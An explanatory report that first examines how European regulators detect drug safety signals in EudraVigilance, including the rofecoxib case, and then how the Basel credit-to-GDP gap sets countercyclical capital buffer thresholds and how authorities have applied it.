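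These actions vary greatly in how much they matter to patients. One of the 26 changes concerned eyelash growth in people taking the cancer drug afatinib, while another concerned progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, an often fatal brain infection, in people treated with certain engineered immune cells. The committee added a warning letter to doctors in only one case, which involved the antipsychotic clozapine. Doctors had known for decades that clozapine can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, but the signal concerned a new aspect of that risk that could affect how they guard against it. If only a letter or a referral counts as a major outcome, two of the 60 signals had one.

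The number of detailed reviews has fallen every year since 2020, when it was 1,888. The agency describes the share of signals that pass validation as relatively stable, at about 3%. Better filtering should have raised that share, so it probably doesn't explain the decline.

### Companies as a second pair of eyes

Drug companies know their own products well, so EU law originally required them to monitor EudraVigilance continuously and report any validated signal to the regulators immediately. The authorities began with a pilot in February 2018 that covered a limited list of substances.

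By December 2025 regulators had received 61 standalone notifications, according to the European Medicines Agency. They judged 13 of these valid and confirmed one, which the committee evaluated in 2023. The companies had already validated all 61 by their own standards, so in nearly four cases out of five they and the regulators disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient.

Companies may have found more than one real problem in almost eight years, because a standalone notification was the last resort. A company that had concluded that its product information needed changing applied for the change directly. If a periodic safety report was due within six months, the company could include the signal there. Urgent issues went through the three-day route. That left mostly cases the company could neither confirm nor dismiss. The EMA and national regulators were also screening the same database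 and were likely to find many of the clearer signals themselves.

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466 ended the pilot in August 2025. Every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area must now monitor EudraVigilance as a supplement to its other safety work. According to the European Medicines Agency, each company decides at which step to use the database and how often, in proportion to the risks of its products. Companies no longer send regulators standalone notifications of signals. They handle signals through their own procedures, and report them in periodic safety reports or apply to change the product information.

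Regulators' own remit grew slightly. According to *Pharmacovigilance legislative framework*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, since February 2026 they have had to consider "suspected" adverse reactions when monitoring the database, whereas the earlier wording covered only an "adverse reaction".

In late August 2026, EMA's page *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* still described the revised module on signals as forthcoming, although its scheduled date had passed. The 2017 module therefore remained the main guide to the procedure, except for its section on standalone notifications, which no longer applied.

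### Does the screen give early warning?

This work is worthwhile only if it helps regulators find harms sooner than they otherwise would. The best direct test is still the European Medicines Agency's 2010 validation study, led by Yolanda Alvarez, which supplied the workload figures for comparing minimum report counts.

Alvarez and colleagues tested the three-report screen on the important reactions that regulators had added to the official information. They knew when each reaction had first been flagged through established methods, such as reading individual reports and the literature. They then ran the screen on the past data to see when it would have raised an alarm.

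As noted in the workload comparison, the screen would have flagged just over half of the 405 reactions first, by nearly two and a half years on average. The team also looked into the 188 reactions that the screen would have flagged later or not at all, and found a clear explanation for all but 77.

The lead of two and a half years is probably an upper limit. It is counted from the date of the alarm, but an alarm is useful only once an assessor takes it seriously. An assessor with three reports in 2003 might well have closed the file, as the EMA now does with three-quarters of the potential signals it examines. The lead is also an average over only the 217 reactions for which the screen's alarm came first.

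Regulators had eventually recognised all 405 reactions in the study, so it also can't show how many harms the screen would catch that everybody had missed. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that regulators should use the screen alongside the established methods. The EMA still works this way. In 2025 about 85% of the signals before the committee included EudraVigilance data in their evidence, but more than a quarter of the potential signals that the agency reviewed had come from the literature.

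### Rofecoxib and the common event

Spontaneous reports are least effective when a drug makes a common illness more common. The best-known example is rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. In a trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial of about 2,600 people compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

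In the placebo trial, such events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year with rofecoxib and 0.78 without it. At those rates, a family doctor with twenty such patients would see an event about every three years if they took the drug and about every six years if they didn't. No doctor could notice that difference, and no individual case would look strange, because people old enough to have arthritis often have heart attacks.

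The table applies the trial's rates to a million users over one year and compares the results with those for a hypothetical drug that causes a rare form of liver failure.

| | Rofecoxib: heart attacks, strokes and similar events | Invented drug: rare liver failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases without the drug | 7,800 | 2 |
| Cases with the drug | 15,000 | 52 |
| Extra cases | 7,200 | 50 |
| Share of cases due to the drug | 48% | 96% |

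Rofecoxib causes 144 times as many extra cases here. But a doctor with a single patient has much better reason to suspect the drug when the patient has liver failure, and people file reports when they suspect a drug.

The European screen could catch a doubled risk if doctors reported the same share of heart attacks as of other events, because a drug-event pair needs only a lower bound above 1 on its reporting ratio. But doctors don't report heart attacks they blame on age and smoking, so the ratio can stay low while the true risk is high. Once a trial has made the news, doctors start to suspect the drug and send in more reports. The ratio can then rise even if the number of heart attacks hasn't, but doctors already have the warning from the trial.

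A better way to find such harms is to compare people who take the drug with similar people who don't, in a trial or in health records that cover both groups. European regulators are trying to bring more of this evidence into the signal procedure. At a 2025 meeting of the working group on signal detection methods, experts from the European Medicines Agency and member states unanimously made the use of real-world health data a priority for future work, the agency reports.

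In the United States, Congress responded to rofecoxib and other safety controversies with a 2007 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) new powers and a duty to act. When the FDA learns of new safety information that it thinks belongs on a drug's label, it must promptly notify the company. The company then has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. If they disagree, they normally have another 30 days for discussion, after which the FDA may order the change within 15 days. The law also requires the FDA to screen its database of reports regularly and publish the potential signals it finds every quarter. The American deadlines for label changes start once the FDA believes a change is needed, and they limit how long the company can delay. The European timetable starts earlier, when a signal is validated, and limits how long regulators can take to investigate.

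## How was the credit-to-GDP gap turned into a warning threshold?

Drug regulators could test their thresholds against hundreds of known side effects, but financial authorities have only a few dozen banking crises to learn from, and each one is very expensive. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) estimates that the 2007–08 crisis cost the harder-hit advanced economies a cumulative total of more than 10% of GDP over three years. The three economists, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, compared fifteen possible warning signs to see which had risen before past crises.

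### Why credit booms come before crises

When an economy grows, incomes and asset prices rise, so borrowers look safe and banks lend more. The extra lending pushes up the prices of houses and shares, which makes borrowers look safer still. Banks could raise capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) cheaply at this point, but they see little need for it. When prices fall, many borrowers default together and the banks can't absorb the losses. They then cut lending even to sound customers, which deepens the downturn. The economists Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky are the best-known advocates of this account.

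Ordinary measures of risk give little warning because they follow the credit cycle. Drehmann and colleagues calculated how much capital a hypothetical loan portfolio would have required between 1991 and 2009, using default risks inferred from market prices. The requirement was lowest just before the 2007 crisis.

After that crisis, regulators agreed on a countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold in credit booms and may draw on in downturns. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published the rules for deciding the buffer's size in *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee wanted an indicator that every country could calculate in the same way.

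One reason for using a published figure was that banks lend across borders. If Sweden demanded more capital against loans to Swedish borrowers, foreign banks could undercut Swedish ones unless their own regulators demanded the same. The Basel rules therefore require other countries to match the extra requirement, up to a limit, and they accept this more easily if they can see the figure it is based on. A published figure also helps a regulator who has to ask for more capital while business is good and few people see any danger. The Basel Committee nevertheless describes the credit-to-GDP gap as a starting point for judgement, because it doesn't work well in every country at all times.

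### The gap and its trend

In percentage points, the credit gap is:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend

Credit here means everything that households and non-financial companies owe, including bonds and loans from abroad. A narrower measure would miss booms that banks didn't finance but would still suffer from. It would also tempt banks to move lending to firms it didn't cover. The measure leaves out government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, so including it would make the credit cycle harder to see.

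The trend is the baseline. Credit tends to grow faster than GDP as a financial system develops, so a ratio of 120% may be normal in one country and alarming in another. To estimate the trend, analysts use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics. It finds the trend line that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (ratioₜ − trendₜ)² + λ × Σ [(trendₜ₊₁ − trendₜ) − (trendₜ − trendₜ₋₁)]²

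The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data. The second grows as the trend bends, because the square brackets contain the change in its slope from one quarter to the next. The smoothing value λ (lambda) sets how much weight the second sum gets. The trend would copy the data if λ were zero, making the gap always zero, and would be a straight line if λ were enormous.

The Basel rules set λ at 400,000. At that value, changing the trend's slope by 0.01 points per quarter adds 40 to the total, as much as missing the data by 6.3 points in one quarter. With a λ of 1,600, the usual choice for studying business cycles, the same change in slope adds only 0.16, as much as missing the data by 0.4 points. The higher λ keeps the trend from rising as fast as credit does in a boom that lasts several years, so the boom shows up in the gap.

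The λ of 400,000 comes from an assumption about how long credit cycles last. By a common rule, λ should rise with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so if credit cycles are four times as long as business cycles, λ should be 1,600 × 4⁴, or 409,600. Drehmann and colleagues thought this reasonable because each country in their data had a crisis once every 20 to 25 years on average. When they tried a λ of 1,600, the gap gave nearly twice as much noise for each crisis it caught.

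The filter is also one-sided. For each quarter, the analyst runs it on the data up to that quarter and keeps only the last point of the trend. This prevents the test from using later data, which a supervisor would not have had at the time. Hindsight would have made little difference in this case, because a two-sided version, which also uses later data, performed slightly worse on the full set of crises.

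A trend like this needs a long history. Slovakia's central bank, NBS (2026), published a gap of −12.27% for the end of March 2026 but noted that its data series was too short for the figure to be meaningful. The filter also has critics. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) found that its result is nearly the same as the plain change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over 16 quarters.

### Testing the gap against its rivals

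Drehmann and colleagues collected data on 36 countries, going back to 1960 for some of them, and a list of 49 banking crises. They had credit gaps for 36 of the crises. The fourteen alternative indicators included growth in GDP, credit and the money supply; property and share prices; banks' profits and losses; and several measures of what banks and companies pay to borrow.

They tried a range of thresholds for each indicator and counted an alarm in a given quarter as correct if a crisis began within the next three years, and as false otherwise. The window was this long because an indicator can show that a financial system has become fragile but not when a crisis will begin. They ignored the two years after the start of each crisis, when a warning would come too late.

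They then scored each threshold by its noise-to-signal ratio, the false alarm rate divided by the sensitivity, where lower is better. At a threshold of 10 points, the credit gap caught 67% of crises and gave a false alarm in 11% of the quarters with no crisis ahead, so its ratio was 11/67, or 16%.

| Credit gap threshold | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
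| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 4 points | 83% | 29% | 35% |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 8 points | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 points | 53% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% | 13% |

Judged by this ratio alone, 14 points (bottom row) would be the best threshold, but it misses more than half the crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises, which 10 points only just does. They report that requiring half or three-quarters instead would not have changed their main conclusions.

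The credit gap ranked first by that standard. The next best indicator, credit growth minus GDP growth, had a ratio of 23%. Property prices, share price growth and plain credit growth had ratios between 30% and 34%, and GDP growth had a ratio of 60%. Banks' profits and losses did worst, at over 70%, because they hardly changed in the years before a crisis.

This ranking depends partly on which crises each indicator was tested against. Each had its own set, from 45 crises for credit growth down to three or four for the market measures. When all the macroeconomic and banking indicators were tested on the same 18 crises, growth in the money supply did almost as well as the credit gap, though on the full data it had scored above 50%. The scoring also makes every indicator look better than it is, because a signal in any of twelve quarters counts as catching the crisis. But this helps erratic indicators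 more than smooth ones, so it doesn't explain why the slow-moving credit gap came out ahead.

The gap is much worse at showing when a crisis has begun. It usually stays high for a year or two afterwards, partly because companies draw on credit lines that banks had promised them and partly because GDP falls. None of the macroeconomic or banking indicators detected at least two-thirds of crises as they began, and the market measures that did gave many false alarms.

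### Why there are two thresholds

The Basel Committee had already chosen the credit gap when this study appeared. It based the choice on a 2010 paper by Drehmann, Borio and three other economists, and the 2011 results support that choice.

The committee converts the gap into a buffer guide, a suggested size for the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. In that total, a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum of 2.5% at 10 points. In between it rises in a straight line:

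guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / (10 − 2)

For a gap of 6 points, the guide gives 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of those assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. Each further point adds about 0.31 percentage points, until the guide stops rising at a gap of 10 points.

A single threshold would have meant choosing one row of the table above. A threshold of 2 points catches nearly nine in ten crises but often gives false alarms, while a threshold of 10 gives far fewer false alarms but misses a third of crises. With two thresholds, a weak warning leads to a small capital buffer and only a strong one to the full amount. Banks can also build up capital gradually.

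Three conditions determined the values:

- The lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get a year to raise the capital.
- It also had to be high enough that banks needed no extra capital in normal times.
- The upper threshold had to be low enough for the guide to reach its maximum before a major crisis, such as Japan's in the 1990s or the American one of 2007.

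The committee's figures for the United Kingdom, where the crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, show how this would have worked.

| Quarter | Credit/GDP (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Buffer guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005, third | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
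| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before the crisis and reached the upper one a year before, but the timing was still tight. If the authorities had followed the guide and given a full year's notice of each increase, British banks would have had to hold about 1.3% at the start of 2007, and the full 2.5% only in the quarter when the crisis began. Delays in publishing the statistics would have made these dates even later.

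Germany's gap gave no warning of its 2007 crisis because German banks lost money mainly on loans abroad, especially to American borrowers. In the year before the crisis, Germany's credit-to-GDP ratio averaged 11 points below trend. The rules address this problem by setting each bank's buffer as a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends. Drehmann and colleagues estimated the effect for a typical German or Swiss bank and found that the weighted average reflected the coming trouble better than the domestic gap did.

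The same 2-point gap can also mean different things in different countries. It means credit is 4% above trend where credit is normally 50% of GDP, but only 1% above trend where it is normally 200%.

### Weighing missed crises against false alarms

The rule about catching two-thirds of crises contains a hidden judgement about how bad it is to miss one. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, made that judgement explicit when it prepared its own guidance on the buffer. Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014), in *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, gave each threshold a loss:

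loss = θ × (share of pre-crisis quarters missed) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate)

The weight θ (theta) ranges from 0, for someone who cares only about avoiding false alarms and so never raises an alarm, to 1, for someone who cares only about avoiding missed crises and so raises one every quarter. The group assumed that after 2008 policymakers would worry at least as much about missing a crisis as about a false alarm, so it used weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

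It also scored warnings differently from the 2011 study. An alarm counted as correct only if it came between five years and one year before a crisis, because a later one would leave banks too little time to raise capital. The group counted individual quarters on both sides of the formula, so a gap that was high for half of that period scored half as much as one that was high throughout.

At a threshold of 2.70 points, the gap caught 86% of pre-crisis quarters and had a false alarm rate of 39%. At 1.64 points, the figures were 89% and 46%. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following losses.

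| Weight on missed crises (θ) | Loss at 2.70 points | Loss at 1.64 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 0.8 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

The higher threshold is better if the two errors are weighted equally. At 0.7 the rounded figures tie, but 1.64 is better in the group's exact calculation. Elsewhere in the paper, the group gives a wider range for the best threshold, from 3.2 points down to 1.3. Basel's value of 2 lies inside both ranges, so the group reached much the same lower threshold using different countries and a different scoring method.

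Setting θ at 0.5 gives equal weight to the rate of missed pre-crisis quarters and the rate of false alarms. Because the data contained 362 pre-crisis quarters and about 1,290 others, each missed pre-crisis quarter counts about 3.6 times as much as each false alarm. The rates also imply that only about 38% of the quarters with a gap above 2.70 points came in the run-up to a crisis.

The gap also becomes less useful as the fear of a crisis grows. With θ at 0.5, ignoring the gap gives a loss of 0.5, and using it nearly halves that. With θ at 0.7, raising the alarm every quarter gives a loss of 0.3, and using the gap lowers that only to 0.215. Someone who is very worried about crises might reasonably prefer a buffer that is always in place.

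The case for the upper threshold is weaker. Detken and colleagues found that with a threshold of 10 points, the guide would not have reached its maximum before 12 of their 33 crises. Yet the gap had also exceeded 10 points outside the run-up to a crisis in 18 of the 28 member states. They kept the value mainly because it was simple and widely used.

They also called the conversion from gap to capital "ad hoc". Their tests show only whether crises tend to follow when the gap is above some value, not how large the losses will be, so they don't imply that a gap of 6 points calls for a buffer of 1.25%. The maximum of 2.5% matches the limit up to which countries must apply each other's buffers, and it doesn't come from the crisis data either. One alternative the group examined starts from the losses banks suffered between 2007 and 2011. It measures the gap relative to the size of a country's credit,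 and its guide stays at zero until that measure passes 4% and reaches 2.5% only at 20%.

### How few crises lie behind the numbers

The tests use well over a thousand quarters of data, but the gap changes slowly, so neighbouring quarters provide nearly the same information. The number of crises is a better measure of how much evidence there is. If the 36 crises behind the credit gap results were independent, the 67% caught at the 10-point threshold would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 80%.

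The crises weren't independent. Of the 49 in the 2011 study, 15 began between the third quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008, as one shock spread from country to country. The European exercise has the same problem. Only 19 of its 33 crises were outside the global financial crisis, and Detken and colleagues could use only 25 of the 33 because some happened before the data began. Six of the 28 countries had no crisis to learn from.

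There is also some doubt about what counts as a crisis. The Basel Committee treated Germany's high gap in the late 1990s as a false alarm, though it noted that German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards. Detken and colleagues list that strain as a crisis lasting from 2000 to 2003, so under their classification the alarm was correct.

With so few crises, the group could do little to test its thresholds on crises it had not used to set them. The Basel values have the same weakness, and one or two countries had a large influence on them. Of the nine crises that the Basel Committee classed as very severe, Britain's had the smallest gap three years beforehand, averaging 2.9 points. A lower threshold of 3 would have cut Britain's warning from three years to two. The British and American gaps both peaked between 10 and 12 points before the crises of 2007, so with an upper threshold of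 12, the guide would not have reached its maximum in either country before those crises.

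## What must authorities do when the credit gap is high, and has it worked?

European law requires an authority in each country to calculate the buffer guide, choose a rate for the countercyclical capital buffer and justify the choice in public. The authority doesn't have to raise the buffer when the credit gap is high. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) calls this "guided discretion". Few of the authorities' decisions have matched the guide, and more than half of the countries in the European Economic Area now aim to hold a buffer even when credit is growing normally.

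### What the law requires

The timetable comes from the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), as amended in 2019. Every quarter, each country's designated authority must:

- calculate the buffer guide, starting from the credit gap and allowing for the features of the national economy;
- assess the risks from the credit cycle and decide whether the current buffer rate is still appropriate;
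- publish the rate, the credit-to-GDP ratio, the gap and the guide, with a justification for the rate.

The central bank sets the buffer rate in most countries, but in Denmark a government minister does. The rate moves in steps of 0.25 percentage points, normally between 0% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, though an authority may set a higher rate if it can justify it. Banks get 12 months' notice of an increase, or less in exceptional circumstances. A cut can take effect at once, because banks need the relief when losses arrive. The authority must then say how long it expects not to raise the rate, though it may change its mind.

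A bank that falls short of the buffer keeps its licence. In Denmark, it must send the supervisor a capital conservation plan and faces limits on dividends and bonuses, according to *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, a memo from the Systemic Risk Council, which advises the Danish government on the buffer.

The ESRB's *Recommendation on guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) states that the guide neither sets the rate automatically nor binds the authority. It recommends that authorities also consider other information, such as property prices, debt burdens and the strength of banks' balance sheets, and tell the public how they used it. It also warns that the gap can be misleading and recommends that authorities periodically recheck how well their indicators perform.

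The review takes place every quarter, whether or not the gap is high. When the gap passes 2 points, the guide rises above zero, and an authority that wants no buffer has to defend setting it below the published guide. The Danish council treats this as the point at which authorities must consider activating the buffer, though they can decide against it.

### What authorities did

*The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020), a study published by Norway's central bank, compared policy in 33 advanced economies, most of them European. Norway and Sweden were the first to set positive rates, in 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2019, 15 of the 33 had announced a positive buffer, eight of them at rates of 2% or more.

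The guide explains few of these decisions. Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania and the United Kingdom all set positive rates when their gaps were far below zero and the guide rate was zero. The Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Hong Kong and Sweden at times had rates below the guide. The actual and guide rates matched in only a few cases, mostly when a country was starting to build its buffer, and even then the authorities gave more weight to other reasons.

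Denmark and Sweden both departed from the guide, in opposite directions. Denmark's credit gap was so negative that the guide suggested 0%, but the Systemic Risk Council's *Activation of the countercyclical capital buffer* recommended 0.5% from March 2019, and the minister agreed. In October 2019, the Council's *Increase of the countercyclical capital buffer rate* advised raising the rate from 1.5% to 2.0% at the end of 2020, on the way to 2.5%. Sweden's early decisions were in line with the guide, but it later set some rates lower than the guide suggested, citing other indicators and its own judgement. Its rate had reached 2.5% before the pandemic.

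When the pandemic struck in 2020, almost all the countries with a buffer cut it, typically to zero. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Norway and Slovakia kept part of theirs, and only Luxembourg had made no cut by August. The increase that the Danish council had recommended in October 2019 was still months from taking effect because it came with a year's notice.

Authorities had little countercyclical buffer to release when the pandemic began. According to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the ESRB and the European Central Bank (ECB), the buffer averaged only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets across the EU at the end of 2019, compared with 4.0% for all capital buffers together. Relief measures freed about €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area at the start of the pandemic, of which €12 billion, less than 9%,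 came from countercyclical buffers.

Authorities were willing to cut the buffer in the downturn, but most had built up too little for the cuts to matter much. The episode doesn't show how well the credit gap works as a warning, because a virus caused the downturn and no credit indicator could have predicted it. It is also hard to tell how much lending the released capital supported, since governments were guaranteeing loans and propping up incomes at the same time.

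The size of the buffer is a separate problem. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports a Bank of England analysis which found that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The guide's maximum is 2.5%, so British banks would still have had too little capital if the authorities had followed it perfectly.

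### Criticisms of the gap, and the replies

Economists started to criticise the credit gap almost as soon as the Basel Committee chose it. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Wezel, 2019), reviews much of the debate.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) objected that the gap is unreliable when authorities need it. Each new quarter of data changes the filter's estimate of the trend, which also changes the gap for earlier quarters. In American data, these revisions were as large as the gap. A gap of 4 points gives a guide of about 0.6%. If the gap for that quarter is later revised to 8 points, the guide should have been about 1.9%, and if it is revised to zero, there should have been no buffer.

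These revisions weaken the gap as a warning less than they seem to. The tests that favoured the gap already measured it against the trend as it would have looked at the time. Those tests did use corrected statistics, but that probably didn't improve the gap's results much, because Edge and Meisenzahl traced the revisions mainly to the trend and much less to corrections in the underlying statistics. The gap can be a useful signal even if its value is later revised. But the guide converts each point of the gap into a specific amount of capital, and large revisions are a good reason not to take that amount literally.

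The econometrician James Hamilton went further in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018), arguing that the filter creates cycles that aren't in the data, that it treats the end of a series differently from the middle, and that the usual smoothing values have no sound statistical basis. He proposed instead forecasting each value from data several years old and treating the forecast error as the gap. For credit, he suggested forecasting five years ahead.

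Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman replied the same year in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter – at least to generate credit gaps*. They accepted the criticisms but argued that, without a theory of what normal credit is, every gap is just an indicator, and the best one is whichever best predicts crises. They compared gaps using data from 41 economies from 1970 to 2017. Hamilton's method did poorly when they estimated it separately for each country. When they used the same coefficients for every country, it did slightly better than the Basel gap, but only by about one fewer wrong call per country in ten years. Replacing the filter would therefore hardly change the warnings, though Hamilton may well be right about its statistical flaws.

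Repullo and Saurina (2011) found that in most advanced countries they examined, the gap tended to move in the opposite direction to GDP growth, so applying the rule mechanically would require more capital in bad times and less in good ones. This happens because GDP is the denominator of the credit-to-GDP ratio. Suppose credit is 120% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP then falls by 5% with no new lending. The ratio rises to about 126%. If the trend barely moves, the gap rises from zero to about 6 points and the guide from zero to about 1.3%.

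Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) concede in their reply, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but say that some misinterpret what the buffer is for. It is meant to protect banks from the credit cycle, which is longer than the business cycle, so it needn't follow GDP growth. They also found that the negative relationship was weaker when they left out periods in which authorities would have released the buffer. This answers the objection only if authorities do release the buffer on other evidence, even when the gap is still rising. The ESRB advises them to rely more on market prices and judgement when deciding whether to release it. Germany has changed its calculation so that a fall in GDP can't raise the gap by itself, and Slovakia divides credit by the long-run trend of GDP.

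In fast-developing economies where few people have mortgages and few firms have loans, credit can grow much faster than GDP for years without becoming excessive. Geršl and Seidler (2011) found that the Basel method wrongly signalled excessive credit growth in several countries in Central and Eastern Europe. The Basel Committee already tells authorities to use judgement, and the ESRB lets a country publish a second gap that suits it better. Hungary doesn't start its own guide until the gap reaches 4 points, partly to leave room for this kind of growth. Romania and Poland use a lower smoothing value because their credit cycles are shorter.

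Wezel tested adjustments of this kind on 27 EU countries. He estimated how much of each country's loan losses after 2007 the fall in GDP could explain, then checked whether the credit gap before the crisis explained the rest. It did, and it did so better when he used a much lower smoothing value and adjusted for how much credit the economy already had. His data cover a single crisis, so they can't show whether the adjusted gap would do as well in the next one.

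Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defend the gap as a reliable single indicator across many countries and crises, but say it should "inform, rather than dictate" decisions. This fairly describes what the tests support, but it is a modest claim. If authorities can disregard the gap whenever it looks wrong, they can't blame it for a missed crisis, and critics can't easily show that it failed.

### How a long boom hides later excess

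The most serious fault appeared after 2008. The trend is supposed to represent normal credit, but the filter estimates it from past credit, including credit from booms. The high smoothing value delays the trend's response to a boom, but a long enough boom still raises the trend, which then stays high after credit has fallen.

Suppose private credit climbs from 100% to 160% of GDP in a long boom and falls back to 140% after the crash. If the trend has reached 155% by then, the gap is −15 points. Even if the trend stays there, credit has to grow by 17 points, to 157% of GDP, before the guide rises above zero. Credit has to reach 165% of GDP, which is higher than its 160% peak before the crash, before the guide reaches the full 2.5%.

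This is roughly what happened in Denmark. The Systemic Risk Council describes the gap as "very negative" because heavy borrowing before the crisis pushed up the trend. Danish households and firms still had a lot of debt, but neither the gap nor loan growth reflected it. Lithuania's central bank had a similar difficulty because the gap was inconsistent with other measures of its credit market. The ESRB had warned in 2014 that the gap may not reflect risks accurately after a long period of excessive credit growth.

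A negative gap can also correctly indicate low risk. After a crash, banks and borrowers are often cautious, and another credit-driven crisis within a few years may be unlikely. But a gap of −15 points does not show whether credit is safe or is growing dangerously from a high level.

Some countries have tried to correct the baseline. Lithuania, Norway and Portugal add forecasts to the end of the series before they run the filter, which gives the latest quarters less weight. Italy adjusts its one-sided trend by the amount that such trends have differed from two-sided ones in the past. Denmark still calculates the standard gap but also uses measures that need no trend, such as plain credit growth, and considers the high level of debt separately. But forecasts can be wrong, past errors may not recur, and judging debt by a fixed level would ignore the differences between countries that the trend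 was meant to allow for.

### Why Denmark's method is a "previous" one

The Danish council still calculates the credit gap and publishes the guide, as European law requires, but it has changed how it reaches a decision. It lists a method built around the gap as its previous one.

The Systemic Risk Council first published its older method in 2014. Its paper *The countercyclical capital buffer* describes three steps: look at seven key indicators, consider other information, then recommend a rate. Five indicators were for building up the buffer and two were for releasing it. The credit gap came first because international studies had found it the best single predictor of banking crises. Even then, the guide did not mechanically determine the recommended rate, and the council warned that the trend keeps rising after rapid credit growth.

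The Systemic Risk Council replaced this method in November 2017. Its *Revised method for the countercyclical capital buffer* (2017) explains that under the old method, the buffer was less likely to be in place before a shock. Credit reacts late in the financial cycle. In Danish data, large moves in the gap between house prices and incomes had usually come about three years before those in the credit gap. Banks also get a year's notice, so an authority that waited for credit to look excessive could easily be too late. The ECB/ESRB report adds that the change was partly meant to reduce inaction bias, the tendency to put off an unwelcome decision while waiting for better evidence.

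The method now uses 18 indicators, including the credit gap, in six groups: risk perception in financial markets, property prices, lending standards, credit growth, the condition of banks, and statistical estimates of the financial cycle. Some move early and others late. Using more indicators makes it more likely that at least one will look alarming in time, but it also makes it easier for the council to find support for a decision it already favours. Publishing all of them every quarter gives outsiders some chance to notice if the council does this.

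### Buffers held in normal times

Authorities can also depend less on an unreliable alarm by having banks hold a "positive neutral" buffer when risks are neither unusually low nor unusually high. They can release it in any serious downturn and add to it if credit starts to boom.

The United Kingdom was the first to adopt this policy, setting a normal rate of about 1% in 2016 and raising it to about 2% in December 2019. Denmark and Lithuania followed in 2017, Ireland in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019. Most of the others adopted it after the pandemic had shown how little capital there was to release. By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had such a policy, according to the ECB and ESRB. Fifteen had a minimum or a target rate, while Denmark and Norway built up their buffers early without naming a target. Of the remaining 13, six were open to the idea and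 seven were not considering it.

In the survey behind that report, countries gave overlapping reasons.

| Reason for a buffer in normal times | Countries giving it |
| --- | --- |
| It is hard to identify risks correctly, so the buffer may be too small | 17 |
| The buffer should be in place in time | 17 |
| A gradual build-up costs banks less | 15 |
| Banks should be ready for large shocks from outside the credit cycle | 15 |
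| Authorities tend to put off activating the buffer | 2 |

The first two reasons directly address the credit gap's weaknesses. The fourth widens the buffer's purpose, since the gap was never meant to warn of pandemics or wars.

The objections were mostly about law and overlap with other instruments. Seven countries thought another instrument, usually the systemic risk buffer, was better suited to shocks from outside the credit cycle, and Italy has used it for that purpose. Seven found EU law unclear about setting a positive rate before risks are elevated. In three countries, national law also ties the countercyclical buffer to credit indicators. Eight objected to the lack of an internationally agreed framework. The policy also costs banks money, because they must finance the extra capital even in years without a crisis. A buffer raised only after a warning costs them nothing most of the time,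 but it depends on the warning being accurate.

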